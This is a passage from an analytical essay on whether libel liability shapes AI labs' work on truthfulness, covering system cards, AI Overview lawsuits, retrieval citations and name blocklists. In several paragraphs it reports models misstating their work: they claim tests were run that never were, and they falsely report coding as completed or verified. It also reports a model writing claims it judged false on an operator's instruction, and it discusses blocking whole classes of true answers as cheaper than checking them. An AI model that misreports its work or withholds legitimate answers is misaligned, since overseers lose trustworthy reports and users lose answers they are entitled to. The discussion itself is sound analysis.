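AI companies usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error.

The *Starbuck* ruling seems to encourage this kind of testing for repeated errors. But OpenAI chose conversations especially likely to produce errors, and warns that the rates do not describe ordinary use. It also doesn't report how often Astra declined to answer in this test, so the improvement could come from more accurate claims or from fewer claims.

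Another OpenAI test resembles the events in *Walters* more closely. It gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the model admits this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages that the journalist pasted in, then told him that it could not open a link to the full complaint. It accused Walters only after the journalist had tried the link twice more, and would not have done so if it had kept admitting that it could not read the document.

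Older figures suggest that the improvement began before Astra. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relies on Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a fall of about a third. These figures are third-hand and are not comparable with Astra's results on flagged conversations.

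Labs also have a commercial interest in how these results look. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave the model's highest score on each evaluation, whichever effort setting produced it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Anthropic's results support the prediction less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test that covers 41 topics and gives the model no access to search. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. So three years after Walters sued OpenAI, a leading lab released a model that answered more often when it was unsure.

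The scoring of that test helps explain why this need not look like a step backward. A wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 50 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, about the same as Mythos 5 given the margin of error. The table uses invented figures to show how two models could have the same score but create very different libel risks.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
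|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 8% | 27% | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| Model B | 72% | 15% | 13% | 0.57 | −0.63 |

Model B makes nearly twice as many false statements. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for its extra right answers about chemistry, but it would be a terrible one for questions about who has a criminal record.

A model that often declines to answer can still make many errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a multilingual test the model answered "Unsure" 55.2 percent of the time and was wrong 12.1 percent of the time. The page calls this well calibrated, but the model was wrong in about 27 percent of the answers it did give (12.1 out of 44.8), which would be an unacceptable error rate for a newspaper's crime stories.

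The labs have released newer models since September, but the larger gap in the evidence is that neither OpenAI's Astra card nor Anthropic's September card gives a separate figure, in its section on hallucinations, for false claims about named people. A wrong birthday for Kalai is a false claim about a named person, but it damages nobody's reputation. The published results show that some models are making fewer errors in general, but not whether labs have made models especially careful about accusations.

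### Do the labs say they fear libel?

The labs have also published rules for how their models should behave. In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to reward the same preference. OpenAI also told its models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. That rule concerns privacy, so it can block a true statement but does not prevent a false one about a public matter such as a lawsuit.

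In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its models to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also tells them to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that their behavior could cause the company, which comes closer to naming liability as a reason for caution. But that instruction covers legal trouble of every kind, so it is much less specific than the card of libel warnings that copy editors at the St. Louis Republic carried in their vest pockets.

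The hallucination sections of these OpenAI and Anthropic system cards don't give liability as a reason for reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues emphasize usefulness and trust instead. This omission is weak evidence that the labs aren't worried about liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer could quote a sentence that tied a known error to a fear of being sued. The founders of the New York World's Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play admitted that they wanted to avoid libel suits, but AI companies in the middle of litigation have good reason to be less candid.

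The labs' choices about what to improve are better evidence of their motives. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by falsely reporting that it had completed or verified work. Nobody can sue for libel over a false report that code works, but such reports matter a great deal to customers who pay for code. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" for demanding professional work. The *GPT‑5.2* blog post describes that earlier model's appeal as "fewer ways to embarrass you." Time and The New Yorker checked their facts for roughly the same reason, to avoid embarrassment.

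Customers and libel plaintiffs both want fewer false statements, but they want different things from a model that is unsure. A homeowner who asks whether a contractor has cheated anyone may prefer a probable answer to none, while the AI company's lawyers would prefer that the model not answer. Mythos 5.1's lower abstention rate and the general improvement at OpenAI both fit customer demand better than fear of libel. Libel risk may still have affected how models answer questions about crimes, but the published results can be explained without it.

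### Errors that give nobody a reason to sue

Even strong libel pressure would discourage only false statements that damage somebody's reputation. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people the wrong voter registration deadline, some could lose the chance to vote, but the chatbot would have libeled nobody. A lab guided only by libel costs would therefore work on the false accusation against one solar installer first, and might never get to the deadline. Newspaper libel lawyers had no reason to check polling hours either. Other pressures can fill some of this gap. Anthropic's September card has a section on election integrity, for instance, and bad press coverage probably helps.

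Libel also treats false praise differently from false blame. Suppose a contractor has taken deposits from six families and disappeared. If a chatbot falsely accuses an honest competitor, the competitor can sue. If it says that the dishonest contractor has a clean record, the contractor has no reason to complain, and a seventh family that relies on the answer has no libel claim. Training shaped by libel would make a model less likely to repeat true accusations but no less likely to offer unfounded reassurance. Users could get too favorable a picture of local businesses, even if the model made fewer errors overall.

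Another of Anthropic's tests, MASK, shows a similar pattern, though probably for a different reason. It measures whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models because it was more likely to follow instructions from whoever had set it up to write things it treated as false, such as claims that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described these claims as false but "low-harm." That may be a sensible judgment about the pyramids, but a lab that measured harm by legal exposure would judge any falsehood low-harm if nobody could sue over it.

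### When a test result becomes evidence

A lab that wants fewer errors has to measure them, and those measurements can end up in court. In *Walters*, the judge treated OpenAI's work against hallucination as evidence of care. According to AEI, she also found that Walters had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false. A lab can know that its product sometimes makes mistakes without knowing that a particular sentence is wrong.

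Measuring an average error rate therefore seems fairly safe. If a lab cuts the share of its model's answers that contain an error from 10 percent to 5 percent, it has a record of its effort, and neither figure proves that anyone knew about a false statement about Mark Walters.

A list of specific errors is riskier to keep. Suppose a lab asks its model about 10,000 small companies and finds 40 false accusations. It corrects 30 but cannot fix the other 10 before the release date, and releases the model anyway. If one of those ten companies sues, the test results will show that the lab was unusually careful and that it knew about this exact falsehood. A rival lab that never ran the test can truthfully say that nobody there knew. The actual malice rule gave newspapers a similar reason not to check stories too closely.

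Starbuck's suit raises the question of what Google knew. So far, Starbuck has relied on his complaints to the company and on Gemini's supposed confession of bias, part of a theory of actual malice that *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls "sensational." If Google tested its models on the claims in Starbuck's letters, the results would be much better evidence. They would help Google if the models had stopped making the claims, and Starbuck if the models still made them and Google kept the models running.

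New research tools may produce even more awkward records. Anthropic's September card describes a "natural language autoencoder," which converts a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a written explanation. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that one of its game-playing programs had won "decisively" in tests the model had never run. The tool's explanations of that passage included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment." If a similar tool worked on claims about people, a lab could catch some fabricated accusations before anyone complained.

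A signal inside the model would not by itself prove actual malice, because nobody at the lab would know about it. It might be enough if an employee had read the tool's explanation and left the answer in place. The explanations can also be wrong. A cautious lawyer might advise the lab not to run the tool on answers about real people.

That would be bad for accuracy, and it also carries legal risks. Private plaintiffs can win by proving negligence, and a lab that has never tested for false accusations will struggle to show reasonable care, especially if its competitors publish such tests. Legal risk evidently hasn't stopped OpenAI from recording specific errors, because it checks whether new models repeat those that users have flagged. It removes identifying details from those conversations, which protects users. If this also removes the names of people in the answers, the test could miss a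 repeated accusation against a particular person.

Labs will probably measure and publish average error rates freely, but be much more nervous about lists of false statements about named people. Courts could reduce that nervousness by giving labs credit for finding errors and promptly trying to fix them, much as Justice Fortas wanted to protect a speaker who had tried in good faith to check. Without such credit, the easiest way for a lab to deal with the ten remaining companies is to stop the model from discussing them.

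### What would prove the prediction wrong

A researcher could test the prediction by asking successive models about equally obscure people. Half the questions would invite an unsupported accusation, for example by asking what crime someone committed. The other half would invite an unsupported but harmless claim, for example by asking where someone went to college.

Suppose today's models made something up in response to 20 percent of questions about crimes and 20 percent of questions about colleges. If later models did so for 5 percent of the questions about crimes and 15 percent of those about colleges, the prediction would have succeeded. If both rates fell to 5 percent, the prediction would have failed, because customers' demand for accuracy would explain the improvement just as well. If courts have decided several of these cases on the merits by the end of 2028, and new models are still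 no more careful about crimes than about colleges, libel has not shaped truthfulness training the way it shaped newspaper reporting.

The test should also include accusations that are true and well documented, such as those against the solar companies that Minnesota did sue. A lab could eliminate false accusations by training the model to say "I don't know" whenever a question mentioned a crime. If correct answers about real convictions fell along with the false ones, liability would only have made the model withhold answers.

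Fear of libel would be hard to separate from a sincere wish not to hurt people, since both would make a lab more careful about accusations. One way is to compare how a lab's models answer questions about living people and about people who died recently. American libel law generally does not protect the dead, but a false accusation can still hurt their families. A lab mainly worried about lawsuits would therefore be noticeably more careful about the living, which a lab mainly worried about hurting people would have little reason to do.

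## 2023 to 2026: retrieval grounding and citations under liability pressure

Retrieval grounding lets a model look up whether Minnesota sued a particular solar installer, even if it never learned this in training. This is the closest thing in AI to the 1930s newsroom rule that a reporter needed a permanent record before accusing anyone.

If liability affects labs as it affected newspapers, their products should paraphrase less and attribute more, at least when an answer accuses somebody. A product would write that the attorney general accused a company in April 2022 of tricking homeowners, and link to the announcement, instead of writing that the company tricked them. Both readers and programs can check the attributed sentence. Newspapers made this change partly because libel law gave special protection to accounts of official records. AI companies can use some of the same protections, but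 only if their products stop rewriting sources so freely.

### How a grounded answer goes wrong

A grounded answer takes four steps. The product turns the question into a search query, selects passages from the pages it finds, has the model write an answer with those passages in its prompt, and attaches links. None of these steps guarantees that a linked page supports the sentence beside it.

The simplest failure is a bad source. If a local news site falsely reports that a contractor went to prison, even an accurate summary will repeat the falsehood.

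The system can also mistake two companies for one, as it did in Munich. The written judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces two AI Overviews about Verlagshaus24, the online shop of one of the publishers that sued. On January 20, 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an answer that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and ignored letters. The warnings were about another company, whose name also combined a German word for publisher with the number 24. Six days later, a second Overview stated that the shop was "also known as" that company. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. Even if the article was accurate about the other company, a faithful summary of it became libelous when the system applied it to Verlagshaus24.

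The Overview about Wolf River Electric shows how a model can write a sentence that no source supports. It began with a false attribution, "According to recent news reports." Its four sources included a customer review on Angie's List and two pages from April 2022, more than two years old. One of those pages was the attorney general's announcement, which named ten parties, none of them Wolf River. Wolf River points out in its complaint that a paragraph on high-pressure tactics cited a Better Business Bureau review of the company. The system had found pages about Wolf River and pages about a lawsuit, but apparently none about a lawsuit against Wolf River.

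Google's suggested searches may have made both errors more likely. Autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, and it suggested the word for "scam" after Verlagshaus24. Google says these suggestions reflect common searches, and a careful homeowner might search for lawsuits before hiring anyone. But a search for a company's name plus "scam" will favor pages about scams, even if none of them concerns that company, and the model then has to detect that the pages don't answer the question.

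### What the press gets for naming its source

Attribution alone is weak protection, because anyone who repeats a libel is ordinarily as liable as if they had made the accusation. "According to a local newspaper, the contractor is a thief" can still libel an honest contractor. Annie Oakley collected money from dozens of newspapers under this rule. American law has since made exceptions that each protect a particular kind of sourcing.

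The fair report privilege protects a fair and accurate account of an official record or proceeding, even if the accusation in it is false. It would cover a newspaper that accurately reported Minnesota's claims against the ten parties. The account may also have to make clear where the accusation came from. In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a federal appeals court refused the privilege to a magazine that had not shown it was drawing on an official report.

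An AI company could plausibly use this privilege, since it doesn't obviously require a human reporter, but the company would have to get both the name and the stage of the case right. Wolf River's Overview got the name wrong. If Sergii Grybniak describes the answers about him correctly, they got the stage wrong by presenting the SEC's accusation of fraud as a court's finding. A link to the SEC's complaint would not help if the sentence beside it misreports the complaint.

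In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court excused a newspaper that had reprinted a false dispatch from a reputable agency. Many states later adopted this rule, known as the wire service defense, though it came thirty years too late for the papers that Oakley sued. The defense applies only if the newspaper had no reason to doubt the story and did not substantially change it. A chatbot that reproduced an Associated Press report word for word would have a decent argument for using it, but an Overview that blends four pages into new paragraphs would not.

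Labs warn everyone that their models make mistakes. This disclaimer could help a lab but hurt customers that publish its model's answers. Such a customer might try to defend itself against a libel claim as a newspaper does when it reprints a wire service story, but the disclaimer gives it a reason to doubt every answer.

Neutral reportage is narrower and less secure. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court protected a New York Times story reporting that Audubon officials had accused certain scientists of being paid to lie about pesticides and birds. The story included the scientists' denials, and the court considered it an accurate, neutral account of serious charges by a prominent organization against public figures. Many American courts have declined to follow the decision. Where the doctrine applies, it could protect an AI answer that names the accuser,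 reports the charge accurately and includes the denial, but an answer that opens with "Yes" is not neutral because it endorses the charge.

All these defenses require that somebody else made the accusation. They can help with the bad-source failure, but not when a company's product mixed up two firms or invented a lawsuit. AI companies therefore have a good reason to attribute each accusation to the person who made it, if they expect to need the defenses. If American courts decide that Section 230 covers accurate quotation, a lab could safely quote almost anybody, including an anonymous reviewer who is lying.

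### When a paraphrase becomes a new statement

*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) offers a way to tell harmless rewording from a new accusation. Janet Malcolm's profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson contained long quotations that he denied saying. In one, he called himself an "intellectual gigolo," a phrase that did not appear on the interview tapes. The U.S. Supreme Court thought a jury could find that the quotation materially changed what he had told her. But the Court saw no material change where Malcolm quoted him as saying he had taken a new name because "it sounded better," when on tape he had said he "just liked it."

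The Court reasoned that readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words, so a writer cannot defend an altered quotation as a reasonable interpretation. A writer who openly interprets an ambiguous source has more legal latitude. For an AI company, a made-up quotation is legally worse than a loose paraphrase, but it is also easier to detect. A program can search the source for the quoted words, while checking a paraphrase requires a judgment about meaning.

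Suppose a customer writes, "I paid for the digital edition in March and still can't open it." An AI answer could keep the meaning by reporting that one reviewer had trouble opening a digital purchase. One of the Munich Overviews instead stated that the company did not activate digital content people had paid for. If its source was a review like this one, the Overview presented one customer's bad experience as the company's practice. Under the test in *Masson*, that would be a material change, even though the Overview was not quoting the review.

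The Munich court reached a similar result by looking at who had written the words. Google pointed to negative reviews and forum posts about the publishers. The court answered that these did not contain the Overview's statements in that form, and that Google had made the claims its own by composing new sentences from this material. The statements were damaging, so Google had to show that they were true, and posts by unknown customers were not enough. The court was more lenient about a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because it didn't consider the claim damaging enough to require Google to show it was true, and the publishers had not disproved it.

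The court rejected Google's argument about its links by applying a German press rule about people who read only the front page. Under that rule, a headline that makes a complete statement has to be right, even if the article inside corrects it. An Overview likewise makes sense without its links. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everybody knew they had to check every link.

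At least in Germany, this reasoning makes it hard to defend an Overview as merely passing on what others have written. The older, more lenient treatment still covers ordinary links and snippets. The court did not consider an Overview that attributed each accusation to a named source and quoted it exactly, so such an answer falls between these two cases. It also left open whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained twice. But PPC Land notes that the court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anybody.

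### How often the sources support the answer

The widely repeated figure that Google's AI Overviews are wrong about one time in ten comes from an analysis by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including models that detect unsupported claims. The New York Times requested the analysis for an article reprinted in the Miami Herald. According to The Decoder, Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google moved Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent.

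In *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) explains that the test used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and collected the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 checked whether the answer was right, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the passages supported each claim in the answer.

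Webb could analyze the citations in 1,609 Overviews from Gemini 3. About 91 percent gave the right answer, including 52 percent that also contained at least one unsupported claim. Only 39 percent were right and had support for every claim, so 61 percent were untrustworthy by Webb's own definition, more than the 50 percent in the title. Of the 4,876 claims, 67 percent had support.

For 158 questions, Webb could compare the two models directly.

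| | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The fall in wrong answers is only about eight questions, so the larger test is better evidence that accuracy improved. The drop in support is harder to dismiss as chance, and it goes against the prediction. Wolf River and Starbuck sued Google in March and October 2025, yet by February 2026 Google's answers had become more accurate and harder to check. The Munich and Illinois rulings came later, so a similar test now would be more informative.

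An unsupported claim may still be true, although Webb calls such claims hallucinations. HallOumi++ checked claims only against the passages that the links highlighted, so a reader who opened a link might have found the missing support elsewhere on the page. Webb also acknowledges that Google may give Gemini sources it doesn't show to users. These limits probably make the citations look worse than they are.

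Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its answers are wrong. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points on the two sets, which addresses the objection about errors but not whether the questions are typical.

The choice of questions matters even more for libel, because a wrong date for a scientific prize damages nobody. The 9 percent error rate therefore cannot be read as a libel rate. The accuracy score also covered only the requested fact. If somebody asked where a solar installer was based, and the Overview gave the right town but added an invented lawsuit, GPT-5 would have marked the answer correct.

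An answer can be wrong even when its citations support many of its claims. In Webb's figures, the cited passages supported about half of the claims in Overviews that gave a wrong answer. Some of the supported claims may have been true but irrelevant, and others may have repeated errors in the sources.

### Checking each claim before anyone sees it

The Munich court thought Google could compare an Overview with its sources, and HallOumi++ makes roughly that comparison. A company could run such a checker before displaying an answer. It would split the answer into claims and look for support for each one in the retrieved passages. If it found none for a claim, it could delete the claim, search again or quote the source directly.

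Even a crude program would help with accusations if it checked whether any single cited page contains both the company's name and the lawsuit. A copy editor would have made roughly the same check against the clipping. The program would have flagged the Overview about Wolf River, since neither 2022 page mentioned the company, and the Munich Overviews, since the law firm's article never mentioned the publishers.

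A model that judges meaning can catch subtler errors, but there is little evidence on how often it makes mistakes itself. Webb reports that people checked the model's judgments on 25 accurate Overviews and found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. At roughly three claims per Overview, the sample contained about 75 claims, so 3 percent is probably two mistakes. A sample this small could easily show no false positives even if the true rate were 3 percent. Because all 25 Overviews were accurate, the sample also provides little evidence of how the model judges the inaccurate answers that lead to lawsuits.

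Webb gives no cost per check, but invented figures show that money may not be the main obstacle. Suppose a product gives a million answers a day. Ten thousand of them accuse a named person or company of something, and ten of those accusations are false and unsupported. At one cent each, checking only the accusations would cost $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is less than the $50,000 that one libel claim cost in the earlier examples.

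If the checker misjudges 3 percent of claims in each direction, it will usually catch all ten false accusations but also flag about 300 well-supported ones every day. If the product deletes whatever the checker flags, it will remove about thirty well-supported accusations for every false one, which a company worried only about libel would readily accept.

Applying the same rule to every sentence would have removed about a third of the claims in Webb's sample, many of them presumably true. So a company that checks its answers will probably do it selectively, and liability gives it a reason to start with accusations. Searching again before deleting a claim would preserve more of the true ones, but it would make the reader wait.

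### What grounding makes people trust

Grounding means trusting search results instead of a model's memory. For a small business, those results may be a handful of reviews and an old news story. A rival could supply all the citations an AI answer needs by posting a few false complaints. A claim-by-claim checker would approve that answer because it tests only whether a source supports each sentence, not whether the source is right.

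Retrieval can also repeat libels that have already been retracted. The Scranton Truth copied the Oakley story from the Philadelphia Press after the Press had retracted it, and an AI product can do the same if its search finds the original article and misses the correction. Unlike a telegraph editor, the product can look for a retraction every time it answers, at almost no cost. A company that wanted protection under the wire service defense would have good reason to do so, since a retraction it had retrieved would be an obvious reason to doubt the story.

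A stronger preference for official records would create a different bias. Suppose a police report states that a man attacked an officer, while two witnesses write on a neighborhood website that he did not. An accurate summary of the report is usually privileged even if the report is false. Repeating the witnesses' claim that the officer lied is riskier, because the website is not an official record and the officer could sue. A product designed to minimize libel risk would therefore include the police account and omit the witnesses' account.

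The newsroom rule requiring written proof had the same weakness, but reporters could make up for it by finding new evidence, such as by calling witnesses, getting a signed statement and asking the police to respond. A retrieval system can only choose among existing documents. If six families have lost deposits to a contractor and no agency has acted, an answer based only on official records will suggest that he has done nothing wrong.

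### One error in many answers

The false report of Oakley's arrest reached dozens of newspapers because they all bought copy from the same wire services. AI products that share a model or a search index could spread an error in much the same way. Wolf River's complaint includes an example from within Google. One AI Overview described the company as a solar installer being sued by the attorney general, and another listed it among "solar lending companies," although it does not lend money.

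Grybniak's suits suggest that separate systems can also make the same mistake, since Google and X built different models. Both models may have misread the same public documents. Two lawsuits cannot show how common this is, especially since a plaintiff who finds the same error in two products is more likely to sue than one who finds it in just one.

When Google makes the error, liability should encourage checking more effectively than it did among newspapers that ran wire copy, as long as somebody complains. Each newspaper in 1903 faced its own suit and would have had to pay for its own telegram to Chicago. Google bears the cost of every Overview it shows, and one correction to its index or filters can fix thousands of answers.

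The same problem arises when thousands of businesses rent the same model. If a real estate site's chatbot libeled a builder, the site would be in the same position as the Scranton newspaper. The site would have published the statement but could not retrain the model that wrote it, and its easiest remedy would be to stop the chatbot from discussing builders. Only the lab could correct the error for everyone, and it might never hear about the complaint.

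### What Google changed

Google has made the sources of its AI Overviews more visible since the Munich ruling of May 28, 2026. In October it announced clearer links and more context about sources (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) describes more links within the text of Overviews and of AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In November, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on a new Google document about attribution and factuality in these features.

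The change began before the rulings, so they can't explain why it started, though it looks like the move toward attribution that the prediction expects. Search Engine Roundtable reported in February that groups of source links would pop up when a user hovered over them. Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, published three weeks before the Munich ruling, announced links beside the relevant text, such as a touring guide linked next to a bullet point on terrain in a search about cycling in California.

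Publishers' anger about lost readers is a more convincing explanation for the more prominent links. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks to top-ranking pages fell by 34.5 percent when an Overview appeared. Publishers complained to the European Commission in June 2025, and the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of content for AI that December. More prominent links address that complaint directly. They offer little protection against libel claims, since courts in Munich and Illinois both refused to accept a link as an excuse for a false sentence.

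Google also had a reason not to present any change as a response to the Munich ruling. It had said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and a public concession might have weakened its case, so the lack of a stated connection proves little. Better evidence would be a change that treated accusations differently from cycling routes, such as showing an allegation of fraud only when a linked page names the accused company.

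By the time of the judgment, Google's answers about the Munich publishers had changed. Searches for the shop's name and "scam" were producing Overviews that explicitly warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious firm, as a good copy editor might have done. Google attributed the disappearance of the old text to a revision through machine learning. The court still granted the injunction, because Google had not formally promised to stop making the false claims and could not rule out that its system would generate them again.

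## 2023 to 2026: refusals, blocked names and over-caution

If Google had shown no Overview for any search that paired a company's name with "scam," it would not have had to correct its answers about the Munich shop. Newspapers often dropped risky stories too, but an AI company can withhold millions of answers with one rule.

If labs respond to libel risk as newspapers did, they will withhold whole classes of answers wherever checking costs more than the answers earn. They will most often withhold answers about people who threaten to sue.

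### When blocking costs less than checking

Suppose users ask a chatbot a million questions a year about crimes by named people, and the company earns a cent per answer, or $10,000. If one of those answers has a 5 percent chance each year of leading to a suit that costs $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. A company that cared only about money would block the questions. It would do so even if all but a handful of the answers were true, because the calculation doesn't include the share of answers that are true.

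Now suppose an automatic checker costing $2,000 a year cuts the chance of a suit tenfold, to 0.5 percent. The expected cost of suits falls to $5,000 and the total cost to $7,000, so the company makes $3,000 by answering. If the checker only halved the risk, the company would still lose money by answering, because the expected cost of suits would be $25,000, more than the answers earn.

The difference is greater for a single person. In the earlier example, investigating a complaint cost $1,000. If users ask a thousand questions a year about the man who complained, and those answers earn $10, blocking his name loses the company a hundredth of what it would cost to find out whether he is right. The company still answers questions about people who never complain, whether or not the answers are accurate.

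These figures leave out users who would give up on a chatbot that kept declining to answer. A company with a lot of revenue at stake is therefore likely to be slower to block answers, and blocking is likely to appear first for questions about obscure people and in products that earn little.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not finish an answer containing the name David Mayer. It would begin the answer, delete it, and show an error message. 404 Media reported that asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the same error. The model could evidently write the name, but a separate program detected it and ended the chat.

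Users soon found five more such names. The first was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes, and he was never charged. He threatened to sue. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI settled the matter by agreeing, within his 28-day deadline, to filter out the false statements.

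The filter also removed the true and flattering story that Hood had exposed corruption. Anyone who asked ChatGPT about him got an error.

| Name | Known facts | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened a libel suit in 2023 | Libel |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in 2023 about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented; never sued | Probably libel |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to have his data deleted | Probably privacy law |
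| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake and lifted it | Error, perhaps in a privacy tool |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | No known complaint | Unknown |
| David Faber | No known complaint | Unknown |

OpenAI explained little. Its first statement about Mayer mentioned protecting people's privacy, and a later one described a tool that had "mistakenly flagged this name," according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objects that Ars Technica was largely speculating about why the other names were blocked, which is fair for everyone except Hood. It argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, but that it cannot last.

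Better evidence about the filter came out in May 2026, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators published a joint investigation. OpenAI told the regulators that when somebody asks for a correction, it first tries to verify that the information belongs to the person asking. It then checks whether the model produces the statement and weighs the case, including whether the person is a public figure. If the statement is wrong, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it further. If that doesn't work, it can put the person's name on a blocklist, and filters then catch the name in users' questions and in ChatGPT's answers.

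So a blocked name can simply result from a privacy request, with no threat of a libel suit. This could explain Scorza's case, though the regulators did not say how any of the six names got onto the list.

Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, but ChatGPT answered normally when Ars Technica tried his name, which does not fit the prediction well. Walters had never asked for a retraction, whereas Hood complained first and set a deadline. Perhaps OpenAI blocks names in response to complaints and defends itself in court when sued, but two cases are too few to tell.

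### Holmen: a false accusation with one reader

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. But Holmen does live in Norway with three sons, and the answer got his hometown, Trondheim, right and the age gap between the boys nearly right.

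In March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, filed a complaint under privacy law for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority. A libel claim would have been hard to bring, because it requires that someone else has read the statement, and Holmen was apparently the only person who had read the answer. The complaint describes the harm he would suffer if the answer leaked in his town. European privacy law applies even if nobody else has read the answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

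Privacy law also covers errors too harmless to support a libel claim. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI told him that it could not stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date.

OpenAI sent Holmen what noyb calls a template answer. In the complaint, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model. It also asks the regulator to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data in the meantime and to consider a fine.

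Blocking Holmen's name would be much easier than correcting the model. A newspaper can remove a wrong clipping from its files, but a model has no file on Holmen. The accusation may not have existed anywhere until he asked his question. The model probably built it from his name, his town and the usual pattern of a crime story, in which case there would be no false source to delete. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that even where a source exists, nobody can remove one document's influence, because each step of training depends on all the earlier steps. Fine-tuning might correct the answer to one question and leave the same falsehood in the answer to another. The regulators accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a falsehood will never be repeated. A filter on the name works immediately, however the user words the question.

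The false answer stopped when ChatGPT gained online search, not because of a block or a correction. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained this feature. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began looking people up. The complaint itself mentions the new search feature, so the improvement came first and can't have been a response to the complaint.

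noyb still objects that the false information may remain inside the model and that a company may not simply hide it. That is a strange way to describe a set of probabilities, but there is a practical worry behind it. If a user turns search off, or the search finds nothing, the model may invent a crime again.

In its complaint, noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably a formality, meant to bring the company under Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which noyb accuses of inaction. The commission took over the case anyway, and noyb still listed it as pending in early 2026.

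### Blackburn's letter and the withdrawal of Gemma

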